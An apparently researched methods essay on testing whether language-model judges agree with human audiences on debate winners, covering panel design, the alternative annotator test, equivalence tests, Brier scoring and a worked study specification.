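The debaters should include both people and current models, and readers should not know which is which. Formatting such as bullet points can reveal a model even when names are removed, so both sides should submit plain text within the same word limit. After voting, each reader can guess whether a person or a model wrote each side. If most readers guess correctly, the blinding has failed and some votes may reflect attitudes to AI.

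The next decision is how many people should read each debate. With 6,000 readings, a study can have fifteen people read each of 400 debates or five people read each of 1,200. The second option gives a smaller sampling error, but the majority of a five-person panel often differs from the majority of a divided audience. If the audience splits 60 to 40, a judge that always picks the audience's majority choice will match a five-person majority only 68% of the time, compared with 79% for a fifteen-person majority.

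A sixteenth reader is worth the extra cost because it lets researchers compare the model and a human with the majority of the same fifteen people. Researchers can leave out each of the sixteen readers in turn, measure how often that reader agrees with the majority of the other fifteen, and use the average as the human baseline.

Suppose the audience splits 65 to 35 on every debate. One reader would match the majority of fifteen others 62% of the time, and the majority of five readers would match it 70% of the time. A perfect judge, which always picks the side that 65% of the audience favors, would match it 89% of the time. A model that scored 72% would be about as good as the majority of five readers and well below the perfect judge.

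Finally, researchers should publish every vote, with an anonymous code for each reader, because an overall win rate doesn't show which side won each debate.

### Running the judge and the baselines

The judge should read each debate at least twice, once with the proposition listed first in the prompt and once with the opposition first, but with the speeches in their original order both times. If the two verdicts conflict, the debate counts as half a match, and the report should state how often this happened. Drawing lots for which side speaks first helps distinguish a preference for the last speaker from a preference for one side.

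Several crude methods should face the same debates:

- always naming the side that wins most often
- always naming the last speaker, which matched 67.5% of the majorities on debate.org
- always naming the side that wrote more
- asking the same model who won when it has seen only the motion

The last of these is the most informative. If a model matches the majority on 72% of debates after reading them and on 68% when given only the motion, most of its agreement comes from sharing the audience's opinions or guessing which side is easier to argue.

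### How many debates are enough

For an agreement rate a measured on n separate debates, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

At 72% agreement, the margin of error is 8.8 percentage points for 100 debates, 4.4 for 400 and 2.2 for 1,600, so halving it takes four times as many debates.

The formula assumes that each debate provides independent information, which is doubtful when several debates share a motion. Moniri and colleagues' GPT-4 judge, for instance, usually gave both debates on a motion to the same side. Suppose 400 debates cover 100 motions, four per motion, and the judge's successes on debates about the same motion correlate at 0.3. The 400 debates then provide about as much information as 400/(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 210 independent ones, and the margin rises to 6.1 points. Using 400 motions once each is better.

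A comparison of a model with a reader depends only on the debates where exactly one of them matches the majority. If only the model matches it on 80 of 400 debates and only the reader on 48, the model leads by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The margin of error would be about the same if the two matched the majority equally often but still differed on 128 debates, so a test of this size can't detect a difference of two or three points.

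### The alternative annotator test

Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether the model is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that requires at least three people and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. Applied to debates, it has six steps:

1. Leave out one reader, say Anna.
2. For each debate, find the share of the remaining readers who agree with Anna and the share who agree with the model.
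3. Credit whichever of the two has the larger share. If the shares are equal, credit both.
4. Calculate the percentage of debates on which Anna gets credit and the percentage on which the model does.
5. Subtract a margin from Anna's percentage, to allow for the cost of human readers. The model beats Anna if its percentage is higher than the result by more than chance would explain.
6. Repeat this for every reader, with a statistical correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

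Here are two invented readers who each judged 100 debates:

| Reader left out | Model closer to the rest | Reader closer to the rest | Tied | Model's credit | Reader's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 14 | 10 | 76 | 90% | 86% |
| Ben | 10 | 14 | 76 | 86% | 90% |

With a margin of 10 points, the model beats Anna (p = 0.003) but not Ben (p = 0.11). With a margin of 20 points, it beats both, even though Ben agrees with the other readers more than the model does.

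Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled raters and 20 for experts, whose time costs more. They varied the margin for four models and found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 30 points, and nearly every model failed when it was below 5. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results.

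A tie adds equally to both percentages, so it can't put the model ahead of a reader. But many ties make the test easier to pass, because they keep the two percentages close, and the test only requires evidence that the model isn't behind by more than the margin. Bamberger and colleagues reported 84.1% for GPT-5-mini, but without a reader's percentage to compare it with, that figure doesn't show whether the model would pass.

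Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, the collection of chatbot comparisons from which Zheng and colleagues got their 85% figure, even with a margin of 20 points. However, the MT-Bench data covered only 120 comparisons and three raters.

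For the standard version of the test, each reader should judge at least 30 debates, which is a lot of reading. The newer test by Omar and colleagues doesn't need the same people to judge every debate, so each reader can judge just a few. About 100 debates are often enough.

### What a pass means

A model that passes can replace one of these readers on debates like these without losing much of what the readers agree on. Passing doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, and it doesn't protect against errors that the model and the readers share.

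A pass may also mean little when one side nearly always wins. In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, 89% of the ratings for one quality were the top mark. They acknowledge that a model that always gave the top mark would pass, because it would tie so often, and they suggest giving more weight to the rarer outcomes. Designers of a debate test can avoid the problem more simply by choosing motions that either side could win.

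A model can also pass by following the larger of two groups and ignoring the smaller. Omar and colleagues found this in simulations, then looked for it in 123 people's ratings of chatbot safety. When the researchers pooled all the raters, four models passed, but only Gemma-3-12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly failed among Latinx raters.

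The dataset closest to debates, among Omar and colleagues' 20, is about how persuasive a text is. Three people rated each text on a seven-point scale, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31. Replacing one person's ratings with a model's lowered alpha to between 0.01 and 0.18. The margin allowed a fall of only about 0.07, so none of the 11 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed with the standard prompt. Recent models may therefore not pass easily on debates either. But alpha also falls when a model rates every text too low, which would not change the winner of a debate.

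### Testing for equivalence

The alternative annotator test accepts a model that agrees with the panel more than people agree with each other. This is fine for a researcher who only wants to know the winner, but a drawback for one who wants the model to behave like a member of the audience, because some members of real audiences disagree with the majority. A model fails an equivalence test if it agrees with the panel too little or too much.

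In a Delft bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) used this approach on 200 short contributions to UK House of Commons debates. Two people scored each one for how well it justified its claims, how it treated social groups and whether it engaged with opposing arguments. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B) did the same, and Liu took the median of their scores.

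Liu measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance but is less sensitive than kappa to one answer being very common. The models counted as equivalent if their agreement with the lead coder was within 0.10 of the two people's agreement with each other, and the whole confidence interval for the difference was between -0.10 and 0.10.

| Quality | The two people | Models and lead coder |
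|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The models passed on all three. The result for counterarguments is the most relevant to debates but the least reassuring, because the human standard the models matched was weak. Liu suggests that the wording of the scoring guide was the main obstacle. The lead coder also wrote the thesis, and two people can't form a majority when they disagree. The study therefore supports using the models as a second coder but provides little evidence about how they compare with an audience.

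It is harder to show that a model is equivalent to people than to show that it is not much worse. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, models that were more accurate than people passed the ordinary test 98% of the time, but only 3% of the time when the test also set an upper limit on agreement, with the same margin. With a slightly wider margin, models exactly as accurate as people passed only 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. Failing an equivalence test on 200 debates is therefore weak evidence that a model differs from people.

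Finding no significant difference doesn't establish equivalence either, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. In the earlier comparison of a model with a reader, 400 debates gave a margin of error of about 5.5 points. With that many debates, even two judges with identical success rates would be unlikely to pass an equivalence test with limits of ±5 points. Reducing the margin of error to 2.5 points would take about 2,000 debates.

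### Scoring forecasts of the vote

If a judge only names a winner, its answer doesn't distinguish a 6–4 vote from a 10–0 vote. Researchers can get more information by asking it to predict what share of readers will choose the proposition, then evaluating the forecast with the Brier score, where lower is better. For each reader, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the reader's choice, which counts as 1 for the proposition and 0 for the opposition.

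If a share p of readers chose the proposition and the model forecast f, the average score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right measures how divided the readers are, and no forecast can reduce it. The second is the model's own error. For a 6–4 vote:

| Forecast for the proposition | Names the majority's winner | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Yes | 0.40 |
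| 0.6 | Yes | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | Neither side | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | No | 0.28 |

A test needs both the agreement rate and the Brier score. In the table, forecasts of 0.6 and 1.0 both name the right winner, so they count equally toward the agreement rate, but 0.6 is much better. The Brier score can't replace the agreement rate, because a forecast of 0.4 names the wrong winner and still scores better than 1.0.

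The panel's vote share is an estimate of the audience's. With fifteen readers and an audience split 60–40, the estimate is typically off by about 13 points, so even a perfect forecast of the audience would have an average squared error of 0.016 against the panel. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting q(1 − q)/14 from the squared error on each debate, where q is the panel's share and 14 is one less than the number of readers.

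Running the model many times and counting its verdicts measures how consistent the model is, which may have nothing to do with how divided people are. In Posner and Saran's experiment, GPT-4o gave the same verdict every time on a version of the appeal that divided the federal judges. Repeated runs are therefore not a substitute for asking the model to forecast people's verdicts.

### Matching single verdicts and matching rankings

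Some researchers use debates to rank models, and they can't tell from a judge's agreement rate whether its ranking will match people's. DSArena is a website where users submit data for two AI systems to analyse, then vote for the better report without knowing which system wrote it. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three recent models judge 500 of these comparisons, then ranked the 12 competing systems once from the users' votes and once from each judge's.

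| Judge | Same choice as the user | Correlation with the users' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.2% | 0.455 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 66.6% | 0.538 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |

The three judges have almost identical agreement rates but different correlations. With only 12 systems, the true correlation behind a measured 0.455 could easily be anywhere from about zero to 0.8, so the order of the judges may be luck.

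There is better evidence that the judges' disagreements with users were systematic. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the judges chose it 56.7% of the time on average, a gap of 13 points (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 19.6). A judge that undervalues figures will consistently mark down systems that use more of them, so its errors won't cancel out in the ranking.

Sun and colleagues also looked at 37 comparisons where one report had better figures and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these, and users chose it in 41%. But the same three judges had decided which report was more correct, so their tendency to choose it is to be expected.

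DSArena compares reports, not debates, and only one user voted on each pair. There is therefore no majority to match and no human baseline for judging whether 66% to 67% is high or low. A debate test should report agreement on both single debates and rankings, and each debater should appear often enough for the ranking to be stable.

### Pooling several model judges

If one judge makes systematic errors, adding more judges and taking a vote helps only when the judges make different errors. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. For each pair, people and models answered six questions, such as which version read more naturally, by choosing one version or a tie.

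The judges didn't agree with each other especially well, with an average Cohen's kappa of about 0.4 between pairs. On average, they gave inconsistent answers on 31.4% of comparisons when the two versions swapped places. Taking a majority vote of all eight didn't remove their errors, although these results might suggest that the errors were varied enough for it to do so. The vote predicted people's answers significantly less well than Qwen3-8B, a small model that Ai and colleagues had trained on other human answers from the same benchmark.

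| Judge | Advertisement labelled | Advertisement unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| The eight models, individually | 44.0–48.1% | 46.2–50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

One reason may be that nearly all the judges shared a preference, which voting can't correct. When the advertisement was unlabelled, people preferred it late in the answer, but seven of the eight models preferred it after the end of the answer.

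This study isn't about debates either, and it has only one human answer per question, so it can't measure agreement with a majority. Its most useful lesson is that a debate test should include a small model trained on separate votes as a baseline. If that model predicts a panel better than the leading models do, the votes follow a pattern that the leading models have missed.

### Tests that leave people out

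Human votes are expensive, and some researchers have looked for ways to check judges without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, which measures only whether a judge is consistent. For each of 650 questions, the judge compares every pair among six answers, in both orders. SAGE counts how often swapping the order changes the verdict, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking.

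Even the best models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Feng and colleagues also found that the more consistent models did better on LLMBar and RewardBench2, two benchmarks with reference answers, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.89 across 13 models. This is a good reason to use SAGE to screen out weak judges.

A consistent judge doesn't necessarily agree with the majority. A program that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent, even if no one agreed with it. A high score on the part of LLMBar used in this comparison may not indicate agreement either. That part pairs a correct answer with one that only looks appealing, so a high score reflects resistance to surface appeal, which many readers may lack.

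A majority's judgment can be stable even when individual people are inconsistent. Feng and colleagues also tested people and found them inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, which they take as a reason to doubt human labels as a standard. But when Ai and colleagues estimated people's preferences about advertisements from two random halves of their data, the two estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.97.

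AI juries, in which several models deliver a verdict together, have the same limitation. In a 2025 study, such a jury was unanimous 38.3% of the time. A higher rate would have shown only that the models agreed with each other. To test whether they agree with people, researchers need to collect human verdicts.

### When the judge model is replaced

A test result applies to one version of one model with one prompt. Companies replace their models every few months, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) argues that changing the judge changes the result. Two versions with similar overall scores can still disagree on many debates. If each matches the majority on 72% of debates, each misses 28%, and if they have no misses in common, they give opposite verdicts on 56% of debates.

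Researchers should run each new version of an LLM judge on the same debates and report the new agreement rate and how many verdicts changed. Reusing debates conflicts with publishing every vote, because later models may be trained on the published votes. A sensible compromise is to publish most of the votes immediately and withhold some debates for testing later models.

### A worked specification

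This design would test all three views with the same readers and judges. The audience is adults in one country, and the main question is who argued better.

| Part of the test | Debates | Readers for each | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set | 400, each on a different motion | 16 | Agreement, human baseline and vote shares |
| Second panels | 100 from the main set | 15 new people | How often two panels reach the same majority |
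| Altered versions | 100 from the main set, with one change | 16 new people | Whether people and judges respond alike to one cue |
| Known answers | 100 new debates on questions of fact | 16 | Whether the majority and the judges are right |

This comes to 11,100 readings. If each person reads five debates, the test needs 2,220 people.

In the main set, 100 debates are between people, 100 are between models and 200 are between a person and a model. Each of the ten models takes part in 40 debates, which is enough to detect a large difference between the judges' ranking and the readers' ranking, but not to distinguish models of similar strength.

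To make the altered versions, researchers pick one side at random and replace its main statistic with a personal story of the same length. In the debates with known answers, they also ask readers and judges which answer is correct, before and after the debate.

At least three current models from different companies act as judges. Each reads every debate in both prompt orders, names a winner and forecasts the vote share. The report gives each judge's exact version, the date and the full prompt. The crude baselines and a small model trained on separate votes also judge the same debates.

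Before collecting any votes, the researchers publish what would count for and against each view:

| View | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models already match people well enough | The judge matches the majority at least as often as five readers voting together, and contradicts no more than 5% of panels that split 14–2 or wider | The judge does reliably worse than one reader, or contradicts more than 15% of those panels |
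| Models and people weigh arguments differently | The story changes the readers' vote share and the judge's forecast by amounts at least 10 points apart, in the same direction in both halves of the debates | The confidence interval for the gap between the two changes lies entirely within 10 points of zero, and most disagreements are on close votes |
| The majority is the wrong standard | The majority is wrong on at least a quarter of the questions of fact, and the judge that matches it best is not the most accurate | The majority is right on at least 90% of them, and the same judge is best on both measures |

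To compare the judge fairly with five readers, the researchers repeatedly draw five of the sixteen people. Each time, they check whether the judge agrees with the majority of the other eleven, and whether the majority of the five does.

Results that fall between the two columns are not evidence for or against a view. More than one view can also be right, since a judge might closely match the majority on questions where the majority is often wrong. The third view is the hardest to test, because a motion such as banning cars has no known correct answer.

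The researchers publish the votes on 300 of the main debates and keep the other 100 for testing models released later. At 72% agreement, the margin of error on those 100 debates is almost 9 points. That is enough to detect when a new version has become much worse, but detecting a small decline would require a new round of debates and readers.
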